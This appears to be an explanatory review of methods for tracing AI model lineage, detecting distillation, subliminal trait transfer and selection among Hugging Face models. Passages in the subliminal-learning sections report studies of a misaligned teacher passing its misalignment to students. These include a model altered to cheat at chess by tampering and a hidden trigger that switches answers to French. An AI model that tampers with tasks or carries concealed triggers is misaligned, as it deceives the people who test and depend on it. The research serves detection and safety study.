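Choosing parents at random would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree and 12.5% in a nine-model tree. The last row is a better baseline because it shows the score possible from knowing only the base.

TRACE has a clear advantage with training examples but almost none with held-out ones. TRACE-Edge's lead of 0.05 over next-token agreement is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.21 between its own trees. On the trees made from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents, fewer than it would have found by calling every model a child of the base.

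Besides the 25 LoRA trees, the researchers tested one tree design with full fine-tuning. In this test, both versions of TRACE found every parent when given the training examples. With held-out examples, next-token agreement found 87% of the parents, TRACE-Edge found 50% and TRACE-Set found 33%.

The researchers traced the drop to the tasks that a model's ancestors had learned. Models fitted these tasks better than the base model did in 22 of 24 cases when the probes were training examples, but in only 11 of 24 when the probes were held-out examples. Descendants therefore reliably inherited familiarity with particular training examples, but general improvement at the task often did not last through the next round of fine-tuning.

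### What TRACE takes as given

Every result in the table assumes that the user knows the base model, and therefore which way the links point. These scores mainly measure how well each method finds the links.

To test TRACE without knowing which model was the base, Ogawa and colleagues guessed that it was the one whose fit varied least from task to task. Fine-tuning should raise a model's fit to one task and may lower it for others, making the fit more uneven. The guess was right for 22 of the 25 trees with training examples and 15 with held-out ones. With held-out examples, it was wrong for every nine-model tree and every tree that used only summarizing tasks. With the guessed base, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.710 on training examples and from 0.558 to 0.475 on held-out ones.

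TRACE also requires a list of all the tasks that developers used anywhere in the tree, with examples of each. Like MoTHer, it can't handle merges or missing parents. In the experiments, all the models in a tree had the same training settings.

These conditions are most realistic for a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model. The company has the training examples and can use them to check whether the contractor started from the agreed model. The conditions are much less realistic for a stranger's model on Hugging Face, whose tasks may be as poorly documented as its parent.

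### A trace of the order of training data

Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so two developers who train on the same text will almost certainly present it in different orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that a finished model still carries a faint trace of this order, because language models remember text from late in training better than text from early on. The effect survives fine-tuning. The researchers call it palimpsestic memorization, after parchments that scribes erased and reused. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations also encode roughly when it learned a piece of information.

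The test requires a sample of passages from the candidate parent's training data and each passage's position in the training order. The tester measures the log-probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the tester subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same passage. The tester then computes the rank correlation between these differences and the passages' positions.

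Because the shuffle was random, only chance can produce a correlation if the suspect is independent of the candidate's training run, even if both learned from exactly the same text. The p-value is therefore exact, as in Zhu and colleagues' main test of weights, and convergence can't cause more false alarms than the p-value allows.

The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.16. With a million passages, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

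Kuditipudi and colleagues tested descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two series of models whose developers published the training data in the order it was used. For 25 of 29 Pythia fine-tunes, at least one version of the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower. The four exceptions all had 1.4 billion weights, and fine-tuning had made three of them much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. All 12 OLMo models had p-values below 10⁻⁴. Six models from other training runs, including Llama 3, had p-values above 0.1 when tested against the Pythia training orders.

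The test also gave the right result for the Pythia-1.4B twins, where next-token agreement had been wrong. When tested against the deduplicated twin's training order, Pythia-1.4B had a p-value of 0.15, so there was no sign of descent.

Another result indicates that a model's developers probably uploaded it under the wrong name. The model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, had a p-value of 0.91 on the deduplicated data named in its documentation, but 10⁻⁶⁰ on the version with duplicates.

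Unlike a similarity score, this trace shows the direction of descent, because a model finished before the training run began can't reflect the order of that run's data. But the test does not identify the immediate parent. A base model's children and grandchildren all carry the trace, and a model trained on text written by the base might carry it too. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that testers can apply the method to a single stage of training. In principle, testing the order of each later stage could show where the suspect branched off, although a small fine-tuning set may have too few passages to detect such a weak correlation.

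If an interface returns only text, the tester can supply the start of each passage and check whether the model continues it with the right token. One attempt at each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. The researchers estimate that a test would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

They also tried to trace text from models they could not query. Counting phrases that match the training data required hundreds of thousands of tokens. A more sensitive method repeats the last part of the candidate model's training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. In experiments with tiny models, however, this method lost its power once fine-tuning had used 1% as many documents as the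 original training.

### What each method must know

All three approaches do without the suspect's weights, but each needs other information in their place.

| Method | What the suspect must return | What else the tester needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Short pieces of text | Candidate parents and well-matched unrelated models | Unusual similarity, without a direction |
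| TRACE (Ogawa and colleagues) | Token probabilities | The base, every intermediate model, all the tasks and preferably the training examples | A complete directed tree |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many short pieces of text | The candidate's training data in order and an unrelated reference model | Dependence on the candidate's training run |

Next-token agreement is the easiest test for an outsider to use, but shared training data can make unrelated models agree. The training-order test avoids this problem, but few companies publish the data it needs, partly because they fear copyright claims. A company can still privately test a suspected copy of its own model. To let others check the result, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

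## Distillation and traits passed on through data

A developer who can't obtain a model's weights can still collect its answers and train another model on them. The new model acquires some of the original's behaviour but none of its weights. In July 2025, researchers reported that this kind of training can also pass on traits that have no visible connection to the text.

### What distillation leaves behind

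DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its much larger R1 model. Comparing weights would link the distilled model to Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not to R1, because the training adjusts Qwen's weights to predict R1's text without copying any of R1's weights. If the teacher and student come from the same base model, their weights will match whether or not one learned from the other.

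The student's answers are better evidence of its teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that students pick up their teacher's preferred patterns of parts of speech, but that shared word sequences don't reliably identify the teacher. "The old house" and "a new car" share no words but follow the same pattern of article, adjective and noun. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models also use characters outside the basic English set unusually often, and Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that this tendency persists in students trained on their answers.

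### Comparing a student with an earlier version

To identify a student's teacher, Rawat and colleagues take the log-probability the student assigns to each candidate teacher's answers and subtract the log-probability under a reference model. They found that without this subtraction the test often picks the wrong candidate, because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtract a reference model's log-probability, but Rawat and colleagues choose a reference related to the student, such as its base or an earlier model from its family.

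Suppose the student assigns an average log-probability per token of −0.5 to candidate A's answers and −0.8 to candidate B's, while the reference model assigns −0.5 and −1.2. Although the student scores A's answers higher, B is the better candidate for the teacher, because the student's score is 0.4 above the reference model's on B's answers and no higher on A's.

To test the method, the researchers trained four small models on three teachers' answers to two sets of prompts. They kept the 19 students that improved and added a fourth candidate teacher, Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of them. The table shows how often each score identified a student's true teacher. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

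| Score | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3-8B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Student's log-probability alone | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-probability minus the reference's | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lowest p-values were about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, the chance of randomly guessing the right one of four candidates 200 times in a row. Random guessing is too easy a null hypothesis to reject, since a student that learned from none of the candidates may still consistently favour one. Rawat and colleagues use a stricter test to detect distillation when the true teacher may not be among the candidates. The leading candidate must beat the runner-up by more than a threshold set on other models, and the same candidate must win on two separate sets of prompts.

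*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method that needs only text. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in the student's answers and compares them with the counts typical of each candidate teacher. It then corrects for candidates whose style is close to everyone's. Suppose the student is at distance 0.30 from A and 0.35 from B, while the other candidates average 0.28 from A and 0.45 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The corrected scores are (0.30 − 0.28)/0.05 = 0.4 for A and (0.35 − 0.45)/0.05 = −2 for B, so SCOUT picks B, which has the lower score.

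The researchers tested SCOUT on two R1-distilled Qwen models and 12 models that other developers had made from them. It identified R1 as the teacher of all 14 on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. Ten of the 12 descendants had received no further R1 text, so the traces had survived later training. Rawat and colleagues' method also identified R1 for all 12 descendants on mathematics, but for none on one conversation set and only four on the other. When that method used the already distilled parent as its reference, it identified R1 for only three descendants on mathematics, because R1 had influenced both models in the subtraction.

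SCOUT also correctly rejected R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen base models. With only two such tests, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The successes on the 12 descendants are not independent, because all 12 come from two students of the same teacher.

### The risk of a false accusation

A fair background distribution for distillation consists of students that learned the same subjects from other sources. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) describes a test that approximates one with "shadow" models, some trained on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. The test compares how well the suspect and the shadow models predict the teacher's reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, it identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. But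 the p-value is fair only if the shadow models trained on reference answers resemble a suspect that was not distilled from the teacher. A suspect that learned from a different model's reasoning might predict the teacher's reasoning better than any model trained only on reference answers.

Some reported accuracies don't measure false positives. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained nine pairs of mixture-of-experts models, with one model in each pair distilled from R1. Their method trains a small mixture-of-experts model to imitate R1, then compares which experts the imitation and each model in the pair use for different subjects. It identified the distilled model with up to 94% accuracy, and with 100% when the researchers also built imitations of the models in the pair. But every test included exactly one distilled model, and an investigator with a single suspect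 can't assume that it was distilled.

A developer can make distillation easier to detect by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in its model's word choices that depends on a secret key and may reappear in students, the models trained on its outputs. *Watermark Basins* (2026) measured false positives for 1,000 keys on models that had never learned from the watermarked teacher. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key gave false alarms 4.3% of the time, but the worst gave them 23–26% of the time. A developer therefore needs to check the false positive rate of its own key before accusing anyone of distilling its model.

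Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported large-scale attempts to distill their models. According to Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, the companies detect these attempts mainly through request records, matching IP addresses and other signs in their infrastructure. These records can show that someone collected many answers, but not that the answers were used to train a particular model. An accused company could say it was only evaluating the model it queried, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

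When Rawat and colleagues scored candidate teachers for Alibaba's QwQ-32B by similarity, R1 ranked first. This suggests that R1's text, or text like it, influenced QwQ, but it doesn't show who collected the text or how. The candidates may also have been trained on one another's text, in which case the best match could be a model related to the real teacher. Request records and a match in the student's answers would together be much stronger evidence of distillation than either alone.

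### Preferences hidden in number sequences

All these methods look for the teacher's style in the student's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026 under a new title, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a trait from text that appears to have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

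1. Give a model a system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message) telling it that it loves a certain animal. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. Discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the system prompt. This is the student.
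5. Fine-tune another copy on lists from a model that had no such prompt. This is the control.
6. Ask both for their favourite animal.

The control matters because fine-tuning on numbers could change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's trait. The replication confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and extended it from animals to actors and politicians. The largest reported change was for Donald Trump. The control named him in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student named him in about 78%. The results for animals were less consistent. Students named the elephant, the dog and the tiger less often than the control did, and the share of valid answers to the animal question fell from about 99% to 50%.

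A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's number lists from the control's did little better than chance (AUC 0.53), but the lists probably still contained information about the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's system prompt from such data, even when students trained on the data don't acquire the trait.

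Misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behaviour that developers did not intend, can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that students inherited it from numbers, code and written reasoning produced by a misaligned teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote the text itself and a misaligned teacher only scored each token. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student trained on text the teacher had written.

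*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving three of the original researchers, measures one kind of misbehaviour. The team altered a Qwen model so that it cheated in a chess game it could win only by tampering. They then trained three students on its number lists and on the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original Qwen model and at most 7.3% for the controls. The probabilities contain more information than the numbers alone, so the result applies most directly to developers who distill from probabilities.

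### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. Training proceeds by gradient steps, small adjustments of the weights that reduce some measure of error. Suppose the teacher takes one such step to acquire a trait, which changes its weights by ε*d*, where *d* is the direction and ε is a small number. On an unrelated input, its output changes by about ε*Jd*, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on the output. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs, its weights change by ηε*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's direction is

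*d* · (ηε*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = ηε‖*Jd*‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. It moves partly along that direction unless the teacher's step left this output unchanged. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. The first determines how much it favours owls, and the sum of the two determines its output on number prompts. A teacher raises the first weight by 0.2, so its number output also rises by 0.2. A student that starts with the same weights and imitates only the number output raises both weights by 0.1, and so acquires half the teacher's increase in owl preference. If the student were instead a different model, whose number output is the second weight minus the first, imitating the same rise would lower its first weight by 0.1. Without a shared starting point, the student's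 preference may therefore move in the opposite direction to the teacher's.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It concerns one small training step, whereas students take thousands, and many of the teachers were given a system prompt with no change to their weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the multi-step case with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The student imitated only outputs that didn't represent any digit, yet it learned to recognize digits. Its training steps stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout, which the theorem does not guarantee.

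In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for how prompted teachers pass on traits. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. Fine-tuning a student on numbers the teacher generated creates a similar vector in the student. When the researchers undid this change in the student's activations, more than half of the trait disappeared. For four of the 16 animals tested, the vector could not make the model favour the animal at all, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

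Under the same explanation, transfer between different models should be weak, because they represent cats differently. A vector taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

### Transfer between different base models

In the original experiments, a preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions. A Qwen student trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student made from Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Training Nemotron directly on counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

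Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared starting point helps but is not necessary. They ran thousands of experiments on small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control. For the students that did exceed every control, the table also gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points.

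| What teacher and student share | Pythia: successful | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: successful | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Order of data (Pythia) or body of text (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| None of these | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The large advantage in passing on traits comes from sharing a pretrained model. Sharing only the initial random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Showing that two models started from the same seed is therefore much weaker evidence that traits can pass between them than showing that both were fine-tuned from the same base model.

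When students learned from a teacher's token probabilities, by contrast, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and having the same base gave no consistent advantage. But these probabilities can include those of animal names. When Tang and colleagues excluded the names in one test, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, so most of the transfer in that pair depended on the names.

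The study also found that a set of published Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights had not used different seeds. The researchers therefore had to train two models themselves to make the comparison.

### How fragile is the effect?

Subliminal learning often fails even when teacher and student share a base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen and almost none in Ministral-8B. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompted teachers had a meaningful effect in only one of four models.

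The effect also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One Qwen student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. But the effect doesn't require LoRA, so the word "artifact" goes too far. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is usually absent when all the weights are trained freely, but they produced it without LoRA by penalizing large changes to the weights. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model with ordinary full fine-tuning.

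A test can miss a trait that was successfully transferred if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt.

### What a family tree leaves out

Suppose P and Q are both fine-tunes of the same base model. P strongly prefers owls, and Q's developer trains Q on number lists that P wrote, so Q comes to prefer owls too. A tree built from the weights correctly shows P and Q as siblings, but it doesn't show that the preference passed from P to Q. Someone who found the preference in both might conclude that they had inherited it from the base. If the base turned out not to have it, P and Q would seem to have acquired it independently.

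A tree built from outputs might place P and Q closer together without showing why. It might also show nothing unusual, because a preference for owls hardly affects the answers to most prompts.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats generations of models as linked through data as well as weights. A complete family tree would therefore need a second kind of arrow, from each teacher to its students. A student may not inherit all of its teacher's traits, because a finite set of answers can omit rare behaviours. One that appears in one answer in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 10,000 answers. Through subliminal learning, a student can also acquire a trait that appears in none of the answers.

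If two models have the same base and one learned from the other's text, an investigator has good reason to test the student for the teacher's traits. The student is less likely to pick up those traits if the bases differ, but it still can, especially if it learned from the teacher's token probabilities.

The investigator also has to test for the right trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from its numbers and token probabilities answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name, so a test without women's names would have missed the trait. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), testing only for the teacher's trait can miss patterns in how training on the teacher's data affects other traits.

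### Records and experiments that would show the path

The most direct evidence would be a record of the model that wrote each training example, including its version and system prompt. The system prompt is essential because, in the basic owl experiment, it produced the teacher's preference for owls without any change to the weights. Someone who later tested the same model without the prompt would not find that preference and might wrongly rule the model out as the source. Hugging Face's base_model field records neither the teacher nor its prompt.

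With the base and Q's training data, an investigator could also repeat the training with one change at a time.

| Experiment | Expected result if P's text passed on the preference |
|---|---|
| Test the base model | No unusual preference for owls |
| Train the base on Q's data again | The preference returns |
| Do the same, but replace P's text with the base's own answers to the same prompts | The preference does not return |
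| Train a different base on Q's original data | Usually little or no preference, unless the data mention owls |

The third experiment is the most informative because it changes only who wrote the text. It needs to be repeated several times because chance has a large effect on the results. In the French experiment, the rate for prompts with women's names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs. For a closed model, only the developer has the data and earlier weights needed to run the third experiment.

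## Looking for selection among 1.86 million models

A trait can pass from one model to another, through weights or training data, without helping any model leave descendants. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to compare models that have the trait with models that lack it across a whole population. In August 2025, Laufer and colleagues published a census of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The census shows clear trends in how children differ from their parents, but it does not test whether any trait affects how many children a model has.

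### What the census recorded

Laufer and colleagues downloaded the metadata of every public model on the site and the text of about 1.25 million model cards. The metadata includes tags for a model's licence, languages, task and parent. The uploader or the uploader's software wrote these descriptions, which the researchers treat as the model's DNA. Uploaders also entered the links between parents and children. The researchers did not run the models or examine their weights.

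Most branches of these family trees end quickly. IBM's Granite 3.1 family has 147 models in five generations. Its base model has 18 children, 13 of them quantized copies, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some lineages on the site, however, are nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers then compared children with their parents, trait by trait.

| Trait | How much changes from parent to child | Main direction |
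|---|---|---|
| Licence | 14.98% of 320,065 children have a different licence | From restrictive company licences to permissive ones |
| Task | 23% of children have a different task | From general text processing to generation, then classification |
| Languages | Children list far fewer | Towards English only |
| Model card | Children's cards are about half as long | Towards automatically generated text |

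The licence changes are surprising because some may break the parent model's terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, yet when the licence changes between a Gemma model and its child, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule. Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences in which as many changes as possible go from a licence higher on the list to one lower down. The best ordering starts with the Gemma and Llama 3.1 licences and fits 84% of the changes.

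Choosing the best order after seeing the data makes any set of changes look more orderly. Suppose there are three licences, and a coin toss decides the main direction of change between each pair. Six of the eight outcomes fit some order perfectly, and the other two fit the best order in two of the three directions. The best order therefore fits 92% of random directions on average. This advantage shrinks as the number of licences grows, and with 20 licences the best order fitted 132 of 140 directions, so the trend is very unlikely to be an accident.

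### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues also compared the complete metadata of relatives, using the cosine similarity between weighted word counts. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were usually more alike than either was to the parent. This would not happen if each fine-tune changed at random.

Suppose a parent's record has 100 entries and each of its two children changes ten of them at random. Each child differs from the parent in ten entries, but the siblings differ from each other in about 19. If both children instead make the same eight changes and two of their own, each still differs from the parent in ten entries, but the siblings differ in only about four. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and go in a consistent direction.

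Weights often show the opposite pattern, as in Horwitz and colleagues' three fine-tunes of one image model. The resemblance between siblings in the census may therefore reflect how people describe fine-tunes more than what fine-tunes inherit.

Some of it may even come from how the records are made. Each fine-tune is tagged as a fine-tune of a particular parent, so siblings share a tag that a base model lacks. The same training software may also have written the siblings' cards. A few very large families also dominate the comparison. A parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs, while 250 parents with two children each contribute only 250 in total. The whole census has about 120 million sibling pairs but only about 191,000 links between a parent and a fine-tune.

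Comparing relatives with random pairs is also an easy test to pass, because a random pair may consist of a speech recognizer and an image generator. Members of a family usually share a task and a software library, which makes their metadata similar. A better test of inheritance would compare relatives with unrelated models that do the same task.

### Pressure, templates and habits

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving in response to "environmental pressures". They hypothesise that developers' preference for open licences outweighs their fear of legal trouble, that demand for English-language products pushes models towards English, and that the effort of writing documentation leads to short model cards. Each trend has at least one simpler explanation.

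The clearest case is documentation. About 30% of derivative models have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appears in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not merges or quantized models, so it probably comes from particular training libraries. A developer who accepts the library's template publishes a short card even if nobody prefers short cards.

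The shift towards English depends partly on how the researchers count. When a parent's language is missing from its child's listing, they record a change from that language to every parent language still listed for the child. If a parent is listed with English, French and German and its child with only English, they count one change from French to English and another from German to English, although the child gained no language. The child may still be able to handle French. Its developer may have tested it only in English, or trained it on an English dataset and listed only that language.

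Licence changes may reflect habit, since a developer who publishes everything under Apache 2.0 may do the same with a fine-tune of Gemma. Counting changes can also suggest a trend towards one licence when switching is equally likely both ways. If 1,000 children have parents under licence X, 100 have parents under licence Y, and 10% of each group switch to the other licence, there will be 100 changes from X to Y and only ten from Y to X. This effect is a less convincing explanation for the move to Apache 2.0, because it favours moves away from common licences and Apache 2.0 is already the most common on the site.

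Changes to the Hugging Face website could matter too. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that when the site adds a field or starts generating text automatically, the records change even if the models do not.

Even if market pressure caused all these trends, it need not have acted through selection, which depends on how many children each model has. A developer who wants an open licence can fine-tune a Gemma model and change the label. Changing the label alters the child's traits without affecting how many children its parent has.

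### Separating selection from transmission bias

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates these two effects. Let *z* be a parent's trait value, *w* its number of children, and Δ*z* the average difference between its children and itself. The change in the average trait from parents to children is

change = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + average of (*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of children. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages, and it is positive if parents with higher trait values have more children. The first term is therefore the part of the change that comes from differences in reproduction. The second comes from differences between children and their parents.

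For example, suppose a trait value of 1 means that a model has a permissive licence and 0 means that it does not.

| Parent | Parent's trait | Number of children | Children's trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average of *z* is 1/2 among the parents and 5/6 among the six children, a rise of 1/3. The average number of children is 1.5. The average of *w* × *z* is 1, so the covariance is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the first term is 0.25/1.5 = 1/6. Only C's child differs from its parent, so the average of *w*Δ*z* is also 0.25 and the second term is also 1/6. Half of the rise is therefore selection and half is transmission bias. If every child had been a faithful copy, four of the six would have had the trait, and the average would have risen only to 2/3.

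The trends in the census belong to the second term. Laufer and colleagues compared each child with its own parent, and averaging those differences over all the links gives exactly the average of *w*Δ*z* divided by *w̄*. The first term requires comparing the number of children per model between models with permissive licences and other models, counting models with no children as zeros.

The selection and transmission terms can have opposite signs. Suppose two parents with restrictive licences have four children each, two parents with permissive licences have one child each, and half of the restrictive parents' eight children switch to a permissive licence. The share of permissive licences rises from 50% to 60%. The selection term is −30 percentage points, because restrictive parents have more children, and the transmission term is +40, because half of those children switch. A rise in the share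 of permissive licences therefore doesn't show that they help a model reproduce.

A positive first term doesn't prove selection either, because it measures an association and not its cause. In the four-parent example, the term is positive because the parent with three children has the trait. If luck alone decided which parent had three children, that parent would have the trait half the time. Hitchhiking would also make the term positive.

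### Models that arrive without parents

The equation assumes that every model in the new generation has a parent in the old one. Many models on Hugging Face have no such parent, and they can also change the average. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same census to study how the ability to process images spread. A model has this trait if its task tag identifies it as a vision-language model, which works with both images and text.

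Among the major families of open language models, vision-language models were rare until late 2024 and then increased sharply. They seldom came from fine-tuning a text-only model. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes with a text-generation parent had a vision-language tag, while 1,005 of 1,526 fine-tunes with a vision-language parent kept the tag.

These figures give an estimate of the transmission term for the two groups together. Fifty children gained the tag and 521 lost it, so 4.3% of the children had the tag, compared with 6.2% if every child had matched its parent. Transmission therefore made the tag less common. Many of the 521 may still process images under a different tag, but this kind of inheritance can't explain the increase.

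A better explanation is that new vision-language models kept arriving. About 60% of them had no recorded parent, though some probably had an unlisted one. Many of the descendants came from a few models. Donut, which reads documents, accounted for 28% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and the top three accounted for 49%. Cebrian calls this a founder effect, the biological term for when a new population resembles the few individuals it descends from. The study does not test whether the founders had many children because they could process images, because they were good at it, or because they came early.

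### Counting descendants

A test for selection needs a measure of reproduction. The simplest is the number of recorded children, but this favors older models, which have had more time to accumulate them. It also includes quantized copies, which almost never have children of their own. Counting only fine-tunes, or only children that have children themselves, would better reflect a model's contribution to later generations.

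Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, allow for age by fitting a curve to the number of fine-tunes a model has after each month. They borrowed the curve from research on scientific citations:

*c*(*t*) = exp[λ Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)] − 1

Here *c*(*t*) is the number of fine-tunes after *t* months, and Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The numbers μ and σ control when fine-tunes appear and over how long a period. The number λ, called "relative fitness", determines the final total, exp(λ) − 1. A model with λ = 3 eventually has about 19 fine-tunes, and one with λ = 5 has about 147.

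The λ values are useful for comparing models of different ages, but they can't explain why some have more descendants, because they are calculated from each model's number of fine-tunes. The curve also fits some models badly. For a few, λ came out at 100,000 or more, which would imply an impossible number of fine-tunes.

### How much change would chance produce?

Reproduction on Hugging Face is very unequal. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. When so few parents account for most of the fine-tunes, drift can have a large effect.

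The effective number of parents measures how strong this effect is. It is 1 divided by the sum of the parents' squared shares of the children. If all 4,121 models had the same number of children, it would be 4,121. If 52 models shared 80% of the children equally and the others shared the rest equally, it would be about 81, and any inequality among the 52 would lower it further.

Suppose half of the parents have a trait that is unrelated to how many children they have, and every child copies its parent. If every parent had the same number of children, the trait's share among the children would typically differ from 50% by about 0.8 percentage points. With an effective number of 81 parents, it would typically differ by 5.5 points, and a difference of 10 points would not be unusual. A researcher who treated each of many thousands of children as independent evidence would mistake such a difference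 for strong selection.

To get a baseline, a researcher can randomly shuffle the observed numbers of children among the parents many times and calculate the selection term each time. The real term is evidence of more than chance only if it is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The shuffling should stay within groups of similar models, such as base models released in the same quarter, because otherwise it would swap counts between famous base models and fine-tunes that hardly anyone has seen.

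### Correcting for shared ancestry

Related models are not independent evidence, even after accounting for chance in how many children each has. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described this problem for species in 1985. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) illustrates it with two ancestors that each have 100 identical descendant species. A study of all 200 species would have an effective sample size of two.

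The same can happen with models. Suppose 100 descendants of base A refuse few requests and have three children each on average, while 100 descendants of base B refuse many requests and have one child each. Across all 200 models, those that refuse less have more children. But A may also be faster, cheaper or better known than B, and its descendants may have more children because they share those advantages. The data contain only one comparison between two families, however many models each family has.

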